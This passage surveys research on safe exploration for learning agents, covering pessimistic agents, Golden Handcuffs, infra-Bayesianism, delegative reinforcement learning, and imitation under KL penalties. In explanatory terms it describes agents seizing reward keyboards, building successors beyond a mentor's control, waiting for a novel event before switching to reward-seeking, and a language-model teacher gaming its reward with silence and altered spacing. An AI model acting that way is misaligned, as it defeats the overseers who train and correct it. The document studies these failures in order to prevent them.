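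probability that the agent is never the first to cause E ≥ 1 − (1 − β) ÷ w(μ_E)

where w(μ_E) is the prior weight of μ_E. This hypothesis has the same form as the threat in the dogmatic prior, which had about 99% of the weight. Here a tiny weight is enough, because the agent judges each plan by the worst hypothesis it has collected.

The proof begins with the fact that μ and μ_E predict the same observations until E happens, so the ratio of their weights stays fixed until then. The probability that the weight of μ, the true environment, ever drops to 1/c of its starting value is at most 1/c. So if β is close enough to 1, the agent probably keeps μ_E in its collection. Any plan that causes E then has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent either prefers another plan or asks the mentor.

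The theorem covers every event E that a program can recognise within certain limits on time and memory, so nobody has to tell the agent what E is. This includes catastrophes that the agent's designers never thought of. The designers only have to trust the mentor not to cause these catastrophes.

The required pessimism can be extreme. If w(μ_E) is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, β must be within 8 × 10⁻³³ of 1 for a 99% guarantee. Cohen and Hutter reply that the mentor could act alone first, so the agent starts with much more confidence in the true environment μ. If the agent gave μ a probability of 1/2 by then, and μ_E needed 20 more bits than μ, a β within about 5 × 10⁻⁹ of 1 would be enough.

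Cohen and Hutter think a 99% pessimist could still be useful. In their view, people very often miss patterns that their own observations make 99% likely to be real, so the agent could outperform a human mentor. That seems plausible, but the safety theorem may need a β far above 99%, and evidence is much less often strong enough to persuade an agent that pessimistic.

Cohen and Hutter also offer an informal argument about agents that tamper with their rewards. Suppose an operator types the rewards at a keyboard. The agent may be unsure whether its reward is whatever number someone types or the operator's satisfaction. An ordinary Bayesian agent might seize the keyboard to find out. A pessimistic agent that took both hypotheses seriously would judge this plan as if its reward were the operator's satisfaction, because seizing the keyboard would then earn little. Cohen and Hutter don't claim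 that this argument settles the matter.

### Golden Handcuffs

Ebtekar and Cohen's Golden Handcuffs agent, from April 2026, is similarly cautious but uses a single universal prior and ordinary expected value. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the prior also allows a reward of −L, where L is a large number such as 1,000. After a long run of good rewards, the agent believes it could gain little and lose a lot by trying something new.

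Suppose a new action leads to −L forever with probability q, and otherwise to the maximum reward of 1 forever. Its value is

(1 − q) × 1 + q × (−L) = 1 − (L + 1)q

With L = 1,000 and a known lever that pays 0.5, the agent takes the new action only if q is below about 1 in 2,000. When the worst possible reward was 0, it accepted a q of up to 1 in 2. Designers could get the same effect by leaving the prior's rewards between 0 and 1 and rescaling the true rewards to the top of that range, in this case between 0.999 and 1.

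Sometimes no safe option remains. The agent hands control to a mentor whenever the value of its best policy is −1 or less. With L = 1,000, this happens if every option carries at least a 0.2% chance of permanent disaster, even if the agent expects everything else to be perfect, because 1 − 1,001 × 0.002 is just below −1.

The full algorithm has four rules for each step t:

1. If a mentor period is under way, that mentor chooses the action.
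2. If not, and the agent's best value is −1 or less, any mentor chooses this one action.
3. Outside a mentor period, there is also a probability η(t) that a randomly chosen mentor takes over for H(t) steps.
4. In all other cases, the agent takes the action with the highest expected value.

The random periods let the agent discover good strategies that its prior would have led it to ignore. Ebtekar and Cohen use the schedule

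η(t) = t^(−1/3) and H(t) = ln t ÷ (6(1 − γ))

so the periods become rarer but longer. For γ = 0.99, the schedule works out as follows:

| Step | Chance of starting a mentor period | Length of the period | Share of time in such periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| One thousand | 0.1 | 115 steps | 93% |
| One million | 0.01 | 230 steps | 70% |
| One billion | 0.001 | 345 steps | 26% |
| One trillion | 0.0001 | 461 steps | 4% |

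Around step one million, for example, the agent acts for an average of 99 steps between mentor-led periods of 230 steps, so mentors are in charge for an average of 230 out of every 329 steps. The mentor-led periods have to be long because a mentor's strategy may take time to produce reward. At γ = 0.99, the first 230 steps account for about 90% of the discount weight.

The share of actions that mentors choose tends to 0, as the theory requires, but slowly. An agent that acted once a second would take about 32 years to reach step one billion, and mentors would still be choosing about a quarter of its actions at that point.

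### How often does the safety trigger fire?

If the true rewards are never negative, the expected number of steps at which the agent's best value is −1 or less, over its whole life, is at most

L ÷ (1 − γ) × ln(1/w)

where w is the prior weight of the true environment. With L = 1,000, γ = 0.99 and w = 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the limit is about 6.9 million steps, or 80 days at one step per second.

The proof shows that the trigger can fire only a limited number of times. Each time the agent gives some probability to a negative next reward and the reward turns out not to be negative, the hypotheses that predicted a negative reward lose weight. As a result, the probabilities the agent gives to a negative next reward add up over its whole life to at most ln(1/w), which is 69.3 in this example. The limit is twice as high for the reward after next, three times as high for the one after that, and so on. Weighting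 these limits by the discount factor gives a total of 69.3 ÷ 0.01 = 6,930. For the best value to fall to −1, the discounted probability of negative rewards must be at least 1/L, or 0.001. The trigger can therefore fire at most about 6,930 ÷ 0.001 = 6.93 million times.

The proof does not rely on the agent's confidence that all future rewards will be non-negative. Under a universal prior, this confidence may grow more slowly than any computable function, whereas confidence that near-future rewards will be non-negative grows much faster.

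### How well does the agent perform?

Ebtekar and Cohen also compare the agent with its best mentor. The shortfall at each step is the amount by which the best mentor's value exceeds the agent's, or 0 if the agent is ahead. They prove that the sum of the squared shortfalls over the first T steps grows no faster than about T^(2/3) × ln T, so the share of steps with a noticeable shortfall tends to zero. The comparison covers every mentor that the agent selects with at least some fixed probability. Cohen and Hutter's earlier agent had only one mentor and no known rate of learning.

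The constants in this bound are very large. With the numbers above and a single mentor, the largest term is about 2.8 × 10⁸ × T^(2/3). Since no shortfall can exceed 1, the bound becomes informative only after about 2 × 10²⁵ steps. A real agent might learn much faster, but the theorem doesn't prove that it would.

The comparison also starts from the agent's current position, as asymptotic optimality does, so an agent in a trap could match a mentor stuck in the same trap. Protection from traps therefore has to come from the safety theorem.

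### Novelty as a short stopping rule

The safety theorem needs a definition of a novel situation that doesn't depend on what the designers thought of in advance. Ebtekar and Cohen use *stopping complexity*, which Vovk and Pavlovic introduced in 2017 and Andreev and colleagues in 2018. Imagine a program that reads the agent's history from the beginning, one bit at a time, and can halt at any point. The stopping complexity of the present moment is

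K_stop = the length in bits of the shortest program that halts exactly now

Stopping complexity measures only how hard it is to pick out the last moment of a history, whereas Kolmogorov complexity measures how hard it is to write down the whole history. The first time anyone opens a certain red door has low stopping complexity, because the program only has to check for the door opening. An ordinary moment on an ordinary day usually has high stopping complexity, because nothing distinguishes it from the moments before it and the program has to count to some arbitrary number.

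The related *stopping probability*, M_stop, is the sum of 2^(−length) over all programs that halt exactly now. Along any one history these probabilities add up to less than 1, so however long the history is, fewer than 1,000 of its moments can be novel in the sense of having a stopping probability of 0.001 or more.

The proof of the safety theorem uses threats that a universal prior already contains. Take a program q that halts exactly now. One hypothesis runs q alongside an ordinary model of the world, and gives a reward of −L forever once q halts. It has predicted the past as well as the ordinary model, because q had not halted until now. Connecting the two programs takes some fixed number of bits, c. Adding up all hypotheses of this kind gives

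probability of −L forever, starting now ≥ 2^(−c) × M_stop

If the right-hand side is at least 2 ÷ (L + 1), the agent's best value is −1 or less, so a mentor takes over.

The same argument applies to the history with the agent's next action added. When the agent keeps control, its best value is above −1, so the action it chooses must also have a value above −1. The action therefore can't complete an event that is both unprecedented and simple enough. If K(E) is the length of the shortest program that recognises E, then

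if L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C), the agent never causes E before a mentor does

where C is another constant that depends on the universal machine. This guarantee has no probability of failure, whereas Cohen and Hutter's does, and it doesn't get weaker when the true environment is complex.

A single precedent does not free the agent to cause an event, either. If L is 1,000 times larger than the theorem requires for some event, mentors must have caused the event at least 36 times before the agent can. If the event is a catastrophe that has just happened for the first time, the agent immediately hands control to the mentor, who can shut it down.

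### How large does L have to be?

Setting L = 1,000 makes the agent wary but gives almost no guaranteed protection. The mentor takes over only if 2^(−c) × M_stop is at least 2/1,001. If a single program q supplies the whole stopping probability, q and the connecting instructions can total at most 8 bits, which is too few to describe a real catastrophe on an ordinary machine.

If they had 100 bits between them, which is only about 12 bytes, L would have to be about 2.5 × 10³⁰, and the bound on safety handovers would rise to about 2 × 10³⁴ steps. Each extra bit doubles both numbers. The actual agent may be safer than the theorem guarantees, since hypotheses outside the proof can also make it cautious, and it may ask for help less often than the bound allows. But the proofs give no value of L that provides both useful protection and a tolerable number of handovers.

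A designer could choose a universal machine on which descriptions of likely catastrophes are short. This would reduce the L required, but it would make the prior depend again on the designers' own list of dangers, and the theorem was meant to cover dangers nobody had listed.

A very large L also makes the agent wary of harmless events. "It is now step 1,000,000" is a simple, unprecedented event, so a sufficiently large L makes the agent hand over at that step even if nothing else is unusual. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that the agent can't distinguish good novelty from bad. If a result requires abilities that no mentor has, the agent may never achieve it. They suggest using more adventurous mentors if someone can verify that those mentors are safe.

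Ebtekar and Cohen admit other limits. The agent is incomputable, and although Cohen and Hutter showed how to restrict the prior to events that a program can recognise quickly, the resulting algorithm is still very slow. Ebtekar and Cohen hope that neural networks might approximate the agent, but nobody has yet tested the trade-off between safety and performance. The guarantee also depends on each mentor staying safe in situations that the agent and the other mentors have created.

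The agent might also build a successor without the same constraints. A mentor who took over the original agent might be unable to stop the successor. The safety theorem rules this out only if a short enough program can recognise from the agent's history that the agent is building such a successor.

### Sets of priors

Golden Handcuffs gives every danger a probability. Other researchers think some uncertainty shouldn't be turned into probabilities. They call it Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight, and represent it with a set of distributions. Diffractor and Vanessa Kosoy's *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020) sets out *infra-Bayesianism*, a theory of learning agents built on this idea.

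Its main purpose is to handle agents whose hypotheses don't include the truth. Brittany Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, gives the example of a coin that lands heads once, tails twice, heads four times, tails eight times and so on. A predictor that assumes independent tosses with an unknown bias never learns this pattern. At the end of each long run, it assigns a probability of about 2/3 to the side that is about to stop appearing.

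Gelb also shows how a set of distributions can protect an agent from a cleverer opponent. There are two yes-or-no questions, and each answer is equally likely to be yes or no. Omega, who is good at predicting both the answers and the players, chooses which question to ask. A player who bets wins 1.10 for a right answer and loses 1 for a wrong one. Bob, a Bayesian, assumes that he has an even chance on whichever question he gets, so he expects to gain 0.05. But Omega can pick a question that Bob will get wrong, unless he would be right on both, which happens only a quarter of the time. Bob's true expectation is

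1/4 × 1.10 − 3/4 × 1 = −0.475

Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, assigns no probabilities to how Omega chooses. Her set contains every way Omega might choose, and she judges each option by its worst case, which is the *maximin* rule. Whatever answers she plans to give, betting has a negative worst-case value and refusing has a value of 0, so she refuses.

Bob could also have escaped if his prior had given enough weight to the possibility that Omega anticipates his answers. Gelb replies that an agent can't accurately model everything more complex than itself. This is a good reason to expect some hypotheses to be missing, but it doesn't follow that the missing ones are hostile.

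### Is maximin too cautious?

The obvious objection to maximin is that almost any action has a terrible worst case. Infra-Bayesianism partly answers this by using probabilities as well as sets. Each hypothesis is a set of environments, and the prior gives weights to the hypotheses:

value of π = w₁ × (lowest V(π, ν) in set 1) + w₂ × (lowest V(π, ν) in set 2) + …

Suppose an agent assigns probability 0.95 to the hypothesis that the second lever yields a steady reward between 0.6 and 1, with no opinion on where in that range, and 0.05 to the hypothesis that pulling it jams both levers. Using the worst case within the range, the agent values pulling it at 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.57, so it prefers this lever to one that yields 0.5. If the agent instead puts all these possibilities into one set without weights, the worst case is a jam, so it values pulling the second lever at 0 and never does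 it. It would make the same choice if the chance of a jam were one in a million, because the set doesn't include probabilities.

The objection therefore applies mainly to sets that are too broad. In an extreme case, the set includes a world in which every action earns 0, so every policy has a worst case of 0 and maximin gives no guidance. (Cohen and Hutter's agent calls its mentor in this case.) If that world is instead a separate hypothesis with its own weight, it lowers the value of every policy equally and doesn't affect the choice. So someone still has to decide which uncertainties get weights and which go into a set, and this is as hard as choosing an ordinary prior.

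Learning with sets needs a new update rule. If an agent simply updated every distribution in its set and took the worst case again, it might abandon halfway a plan that had looked best at the start. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, explain how infra-Bayesianism prevents this. Each member of the set consists of a weighted distribution λμ and a constant b, and it evaluates a plan as

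λ × (expected return under μ) + b

When an observation rules out some possible histories, the agent adds the value it would have received in them to b. This keeps its later choices consistent with its original plan. If every set has only one member, the rule reduces to ordinary Bayesian updating.

Aryal and colleagues built the first working infra-Bayesian learner, for simple problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state. In an environment with Knightian uncertainty, its worst-case regret was lower than that of classical learners. This usefully shows that the theory can be implemented, though an agent designed for the worst case should do well on a worst-case test. Gelb's series *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* describes a more ambitious use, in which an agent groups many detailed states into a few coarse ones, uses sets to cover the details left out, and still has a performance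 guarantee.

Traps remain a problem. An ordinary hypothesis is a set with one member, so Hutter's example of two irreversible actions still rules out any guarantee of low regret.

### Ignorance inside the universal prior

The universal prior already contains something like a set of distributions, because some of its programs get stuck and stop producing output. After four ones in the earlier toy case, it gave probability 0.66 to another one and 0.01 to a zero. Some researchers interpret the missing 0.33 as a chance of death. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, argue that interpreting it as ignorance about what comes next is just as natural.

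On their reading, the missing 0.33 could belong to either digit, so the probability that the next digit is a one lies between 0.66 and 0.99. The agent can then value each bet by its expected payoff under the distribution in this range that is worst for that bet. A ticket that pays 1 if the next digit is a one is worth 0.66, and a ticket that pays 1 if it is a zero is worth 0.01. These values add up to only 0.67, even though one of the tickets must win if the sequence continues. This kind of non-additive average is called a *Choquet integral*.

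AIXI is already pessimistic in this sense. If the lowest possible reward is 0, the worst continuation after a program gets stuck is a reward of 0 forever, which has the same value as death. Wyeth and Hutter prove that each policy then has the same value whether getting stuck is interpreted as death or as the worst continuation.

Reading missing probability as death or as ignorance can lead to different choices when the lowest reward isn't 0. In one example, action 1 always earns 1. Each time the agent takes action 2, there is a 1/2 chance that it earns 2 and a 1/2 chance that the environment produces no reward, then or later. Successive rewards have weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, so always taking action 1 is worth 1. If the missing probability means death, always taking action 2 is worth 2/3, so the agent should choose action 1. But if it means ignorance, and the agent knows that every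 reward is at least 1, always taking action 2 is worth at least 4/3, so the agent should choose action 2.

The rule that sounds more pessimistic leads to the bolder action here because the agent's worst case is only as bad as the worst reward it considers possible. Golden Handcuffs lowers that worst reward to −L. Ebtekar and Cohen note that a version of their agent could be built directly from missing probability, by keeping the modelled rewards between 0 and 1 and counting every missing reward as −L.

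The ignorance reading also has a technical advantage. If a program can approximate a continuous utility function from below, then a program can also approximate the pessimistic value from below. This can fail on the death reading, for example when some rewards are negative. But Wyeth and Hutter note that ignorance alone doesn't justify assuming the worst. An agent could instead rescale the probabilities, as Solomonoff did, and value the first ticket at 0.985 rather than 0.66.

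## Can people supply the prior or guide the learning?

Pessimistic agents turn to a mentor when their own prospects look poor. Other designs rely on people more heavily, using human behaviour or advice to supply some of what a good prior would have contained. Depending on the design, the agent's exploration may be limited to what a person would do, to what a person would permit, or to actions that avoid any loss that can't be undone.

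### A supervised learning phase

Armstrong's readers disagreed about whether his story of Heaven and Hell was a reason to look for a better prior. One reader thought that no single prior was correct and that developers should instead plan a "pure learning" phase, in which an operator overrides the agent's controls and forces it to try various outputs. In Armstrong's example, one forced output of 1 is enough. If the agent then earns a reward of 1, that refutes Hell, however much weight the prior gave it. The reader expected all universal priors to reach the same conclusions after a long enough phase, though absurd priors would need an extremely long one.

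Another reader asked how the operator would know when to stop. Suppose the prior gives 60% of the weight to a world exactly like ours, except that many good things happen if the sun blows up, and the other 40% to our own world. After a million steps of training, the weights will be the same, because both hypotheses predict the same observations until the sun blows up, and no operator will test that. Suppose also that ordinary life is worth 0.5 to the agent, and that blowing up the sun is worth 1 if the first hypothesis is true and 0 if it is false. Blowing up the sun then has an expected value of 0.6, so the agent will want to do it as soon as the operator stops controlling it.

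More training would not help, because opinions merge only about actions that the operator tries, and the most dangerous hypotheses concern actions that no sensible operator would try. The objector argued that forced exploration is unnecessary with a good prior, since the agent already explores sensibly, and may leave the worst hypotheses untested with a bad one. A learning phase would help with priors known to become good after a certain amount of training, but nobody had proposed such a prior.

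The first reader also argued that even an agent with the right prior would need to learn. It could not immediately work out everything the prior implies, so its working beliefs would differ from the prior at first. That is true of any physical agent, but it doesn't remove the sun hypothesis.

Armstrong hoped for a minimum rate of exploration that would work with ordinary priors. A respondent described a case in which two theories of physics fit all the evidence so far, and an experiment would distinguish them but destroy the universe if the first theory is true. Whether to run the experiment depends on how probable the first theory is, so no fixed rate can be right. The respondent wanted an ordinary expected utility maximiser with a prior that makes it explore, and refrain from exploring, in ways people would think reasonable.

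### Learning from what an adviser won't do

The sun hypothesis survives training because the agent learns nothing from the operator's refusal to test it. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) treats such refusals as evidence. Kosoy's agent has an adviser available throughout its life. At each step the agent either acts or delegates to the adviser, who chooses the action while the agent watches. Each of the agent's hypotheses describes both the environment and how the adviser behaves in it.

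Kosoy assumes that the adviser is *sane*, which requires two things in every state:

- The adviser never takes an action that destroys long-term value, such as entering a trap.
- The adviser takes an action that is optimal in the long term with a probability above some fixed number ε.

The environment is a Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions, and the agent starts with N equally probable hypotheses. It then follows these rules:

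1. At the start of each interval of T steps, it draws a hypothesis from its posterior, as in Thompson sampling, and adopts the best policy for that hypothesis.
2. Before each action, it checks whether the adviser would sometimes take that action in this state according to every remaining hypothesis. If so, it acts. If not, it delegates.
3. It discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold η.

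As long as the true hypothesis remains on the list, the check passes only actions that the adviser sometimes takes, and a sane adviser never enters a trap. The agent can therefore enter a trap only after discarding the true hypothesis, which is unlikely when η is small.

In the example of the lever that might jam everything, suppose the adviser pulls it one time in ten if it is good and never if it jams, and the agent starts with even odds and η = 0.01. Whenever the agent wants to pull the lever, the jamming hypothesis fails the check, so the agent delegates. If the lever is good, the adviser pulls it after ten delegations on average. That refutes the jamming hypothesis, and the agent can then pull the lever itself. If the lever jams, each delegation in which the adviser leaves it alone multiplies the odds that it is good by 0.9. After 44 of these, the agent discards the hypothesis that the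 lever is good, without ever having pulled it. If the lever is in fact good, there is about a 1% chance that the adviser leaves it alone 44 times in a row and the agent gives up on it.

An adviser who keeps declining to blow up the sun gives the same kind of evidence. The agent needs a prior that is right about the adviser, but the prior doesn't have to specify in advance which actions are disastrous.

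### How good is the guarantee?

Kosoy proves that, for a discount factor close enough to 1, the agent's regret is at most

C × (N⁶ × ln N × (1/ε + A) × (τ + 1))^(1/4) × (1 − γ)^(1/4)

Here regret is on the same 0-to-1 scale as value, A is the number of actions, τ measures how bad a recoverable mistake can be, and C is a constant. The number of delegations grows roughly as (1 − γ)^(−1/4). If the agent's horizon becomes 10,000 times longer, the bound on regret falls to a tenth and the number of delegations rises tenfold, so the share of decisions the adviser handles falls to a thousandth of what it was.

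Under this guarantee, unlike under asymptotic optimality, falling into a trap counts against the agent forever. But the guarantee is far from practical for large problems. With N = 10⁶ hypotheses, (N⁶)^(1/4) is 10⁹, so, ignoring the other factors, the bound is meaningful only if 1 − γ is below 10⁻³⁶. The designer must also fix η and T in advance for one discount factor.

The agent can do much better than its adviser. When every lever is harmless, an adviser who pulls levers at random counts as sane. Always delegating to that adviser would forgo a fixed share of the reward, whereas the agent learns which lever is best. But the agent can only choose among actions that the adviser sometimes takes. A defender of the scheme said in an online discussion that the agent does what the adviser would do on their best day. If there are two actions and the adviser takes the best one only once in a billion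 times, the term 1/ε makes the limit on delegations about 2.5 million times higher than for an adviser who almost always takes it.

### Advisers who make mistakes

The requirement that the adviser never enter a trap is strict. An earlier version of the scheme, *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, in which the agent also has to learn the reward function, allowed the adviser to be a "soft maximiser", who chooses better actions more often. A reader objected that a soft maximiser takes every action with some probability, including those that lead to traps, so an agent that delegates to one will sometimes fall into one. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* required less skill, only that the adviser have some chance of taking a nearly optimal action, but still ruled out catastrophic actions entirely.

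A lucky mistake by the adviser may be worse than an unlucky one. Suppose the adviser once drives through a red light, which carries a 5% chance of a fatal crash, and gets away with it. The agent falsely assumes that the adviser is sane and would never do something so dangerous. Given that assumption, it correctly rejects every hypothesis under which driving through a red light is dangerous, and it may drive through red lights from then on.

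The two earlier versions also allow for *corrupt* states, in which the adviser's behaviour stops being informative, perhaps because someone has manipulated the adviser. The adviser has to avoid both these states and traps. So acceptable exploration, in Kosoy's sense, means avoiding irreversible loss, and the agent uses the adviser's behaviour as evidence of where such losses lie.

Participants in the online discussion disagreed about whether this makes the prior easier to choose. The defender thought the choice was no harder than it would be for any capable agent. A sceptic suspected that any prior used in practice would contain many more hypotheses about capable behaviour than about behaviour that is both capable and safe.

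### Imitating a person who can be asked

One could also drop the reward and have the agent imitate a person. The agent's prior then covers human policies instead of environments. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) presents an imitator that asks for help when its leading models of the person disagree.

The imitator updates its models on the actions the demonstrator has chosen. A model counts as leading if its posterior weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and every more probable model. The imitator then acts according to

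probability of taking action a = the lowest probability of a under any leading model

These probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose.

Suppose one leading model predicts that the demonstrator will pull the first lever 90% of the time and the second 10%, while another predicts that the demonstrator will always pull the first. The imitator pulls the first lever with probability 0.9, never pulls the second, and asks the demonstrator to act with probability 0.1. If the demonstrator pulls the second lever when asked, this refutes the other model, and the imitator may start pulling the second lever too.

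Two theorems support this approach. If w is the prior weight of the demonstrator's real policy, that policy always stays among the leading models with probability at least 1 − α/w. The cubes of the imitator's probabilities of asking also have a finite expected sum over its whole lifetime, so it asks less and less. While the real policy is among the leading models, the imitator is never more likely to take an action by itself than the demonstrator would be, so it never does anything the demonstrator would never do. This holds even in a world that doesn't reset after mistakes.

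In a toy test, the demonstrator recommended restaurants to three fussy clients of a travel agency. Each recommendation had four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant had a Michelin star, and a client quit if the recommendations clearly didn't match their tastes. The imitator had about half a million models of the demonstrator and set α to 10⁻¹⁴. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help on average about 487 times per run, and no client ever quit.

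The proven bounds are much weaker than this performance. If all the models start equally probable, the limit on the sum of cubes in this example is about 2 × 10⁵⁰. Another theorem states that events that are very unlikely under the demonstrator stay unlikely under the imitator. With these numbers, it gives a useful bound only if the demonstrator's chance of causing the event is below one in a number with more than 10¹⁶ digits. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda say they don't know whether better bounds are possible. Letting the demonstrator act alone at first would usually help by raising w.

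They also assume that the real policy is among the models, and concede that this is often unrealistic for a human. Setting α requires an estimate of w, which depends on the prior. They add that weighting the models by program length would not solve the problem of the priors.

An imitator treats an action as acceptable if the demonstrator might take it, so it also copies the demonstrator's mistakes. It can save a person time, but it has no reward signal to distinguish the habits worth keeping from the others.

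### Staying close to a human policy

To surpass people without straying too far from them, an agent can pursue reward while paying a penalty for unusual behaviour. Developers have often fine-tuned language models this way. They start from a *base policy* that predicts human text, and limit the *KL divergence* of the agent's policy from it:

KL(agent ‖ base) = the average, when the agent acts, of ln(agent's probability of its actions ÷ base policy's probability of the same actions)

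If the agent always does something that the base policy does one time in a thousand, the divergence is ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats. If the base policy never does it, the divergence is infinite.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the base policy in this method plays the part of a prior. With the reward measured in units of the penalty, the best policy gives each output x a probability proportional to

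base policy's probability of x × e^(reward of x)

For example, if the base policy gives an odd reply a probability of 0.1% and that reply has a reward 10 higher than an ordinary one, the best policy gives the odd reply a probability of about 96%.

A pretrained language model used in this way is also a prior over which actions to try. At the start of fine-tuning, the agent samples its actions from the base model, so it often tries common human actions and almost never tries a one-in-a-billion action. It may try the second lever because people sometimes pull such levers, even if a maximiser with a dogmatic prior would not pull it.

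In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024), Cohen, Bengio and colleagues argue that the safeguard fails if the base policy is a good Bayesian imitator. Training ensures that the imitator gives reasonable probability to what people do, but not that it gives zero probability to what they would never do. Suppose a trusted person never takes some action, but the imitator gives it a small probability. An agent that copies the imitator exactly then has a divergence of 0 from the imitator and an infinite divergence from the person.

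The gap matters most in novel situations. Let E be an event that has never happened, such as the first email to a particular office. For every model of the demonstrator, a universal prior contains a second model that behaves identically until E happens and then pursues the agent's reward as effectively as possible. The second program is longer than the first by Δ bits, which cover instructions for recognising E, calculating the reward and searching for a good policy. Both models fit the past equally well, so their weights keep the same ratio until E. Once E happens, the imitator therefore gives the reward-seeking policy a probability of at least about 2^(−Δ), and

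cost of switching to that policy ≤ Δ bits

If Δ is 100, this comes to about 69 nats for the agent's whole life, or 0.00007 nats per step over a million steps. An agent with that budget could wait for E and then maximize reward, even if no human would behave that way.

The sun hypothesis survived training for the same reason. Untested hypotheses about disaster make Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent careful, whereas untested hypotheses about what the person might do allow a Bayesian imitator a wider range of actions.

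More training data hardly improves the bound. Watching the person for longer helps only by making simple new events rarer, and Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to happen grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

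*Total variation distance* is not obviously a better measure than KL divergence. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to the same event. Under a limit on this distance, only actions that maximise reward can become more probable, even if the base policy is a perfect copy of the person. A limit on KL divergence has the advantage that actions that are impossible under the base policy stay impossible.

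### The silent teacher

The theorem concerns Solomonoff induction, which nobody can run, so Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on a language model. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral, an openly available model, played the student. After each student reply, the agent received a reward between 0 and 1, depending on how positive another program scored the reply. Mixtral also served as the base policy. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), with a total budget of either 10 or 20 nats for the agent.

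The agents learned to say nothing, because an empty message from the teacher tended to draw an empty reply, which the program scored as neutral and rewarded with 0.5. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent used much of it early on to establish mutual silence. Staying silent then used little of the budget, because the base model assigned a high probability to the silence continuing. The agent also changed the line spacing to fit more exchanges into the conversation. With 10 nats, it established mutual silence only some of the time.

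GPT-3.5-turbo compared the transcripts and preferred the less optimised teacher each time:

| Comparison | Share of comparisons won by the less optimised teacher |
|---|---|
| Base model against 10-nat agent | 84.7% |
| Base model against 20-nat agent | 88.7% |
| 10-nat agent against 20-nat agent | 82.3% |

A budget of 10 nats lets the agent always do something that the base model does about once in 22,000 times. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing, so the agent had probably moved further from human behaviour than from the base model's imitation of it. In longer conversations with the same total budget, the share of empty messages stayed about the same for the 10-nat agents and rose for the 20-nat agents. They conclude that developers should watch the total divergence rather than the divergence per token.

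The experiment was small, with three runs at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which the team discarded because the agent had learned too little. It supports the claim that a small budget allows a lasting switch to simple, inhuman behaviour. It didn't test whether the policies with the highest reward are themselves simple. The behaviour it produced, a teacher staying silent, was rude but not catastrophic. The team thought both the model and the training were too weak to show the full failure.

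### Excluding what a person might never do

The proposed remedy combines the two designs. Instead of an ordinary Bayesian imitator, the base policy is the cautious imitator, which gives each action its lowest probability under any leading model. If the real demonstrator is among those models, the cautious base never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does. It follows that

KL(agent ‖ cautious base) ≥ KL(agent ‖ demonstrator)

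so any budget that the agent keeps relative to the base, it also keeps relative to the person. After an unprecedented event, the models that suddenly seek reward no longer help the agent, because one leading model that rules out an action is enough to exclude it. If the leading models disagree so much that no action is affordable, the agent asks for help.

Nobody yet knows how to approximate this imitator at the scale of a modern language model. Several separately trained networks could stand in for the leading models, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that the networks cover all the relevant possibilities. They expect the design to allow "decently-superhuman performance" at best, since anything radically unlike human behaviour would incur too large a penalty.

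Even if the imitator copies the person perfectly, an agent with a budget for departing from it can turn a rare mistake into a habit. If a trusted person does something terrible once in 10,000 times and it happens to earn a high reward, the agent can do it every time by using 9.2 nats of its budget. An imitator that doesn't seek reward would do it only as often as the person does. A tighter budget reduces this danger, but it also limits how often the agent can repeat the person's rare brilliant actions.

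The penalty measures how unusual an action is, not how harmful. A plan of 100 moves, each of which a person would make once in a thousand times, incurs a penalty of about 690 nats whether it cures a disease or causes one. A person might gladly approve the plan that cures a disease, even if they were unlikely to think of it. None of these designs uses such approval, because the agent lets a person choose the action instead of proposing one itself. Asking for approval would let the agent surpass its human helpers by more, but they would then have to recognise the dangers in plans they could not have devised themselves.
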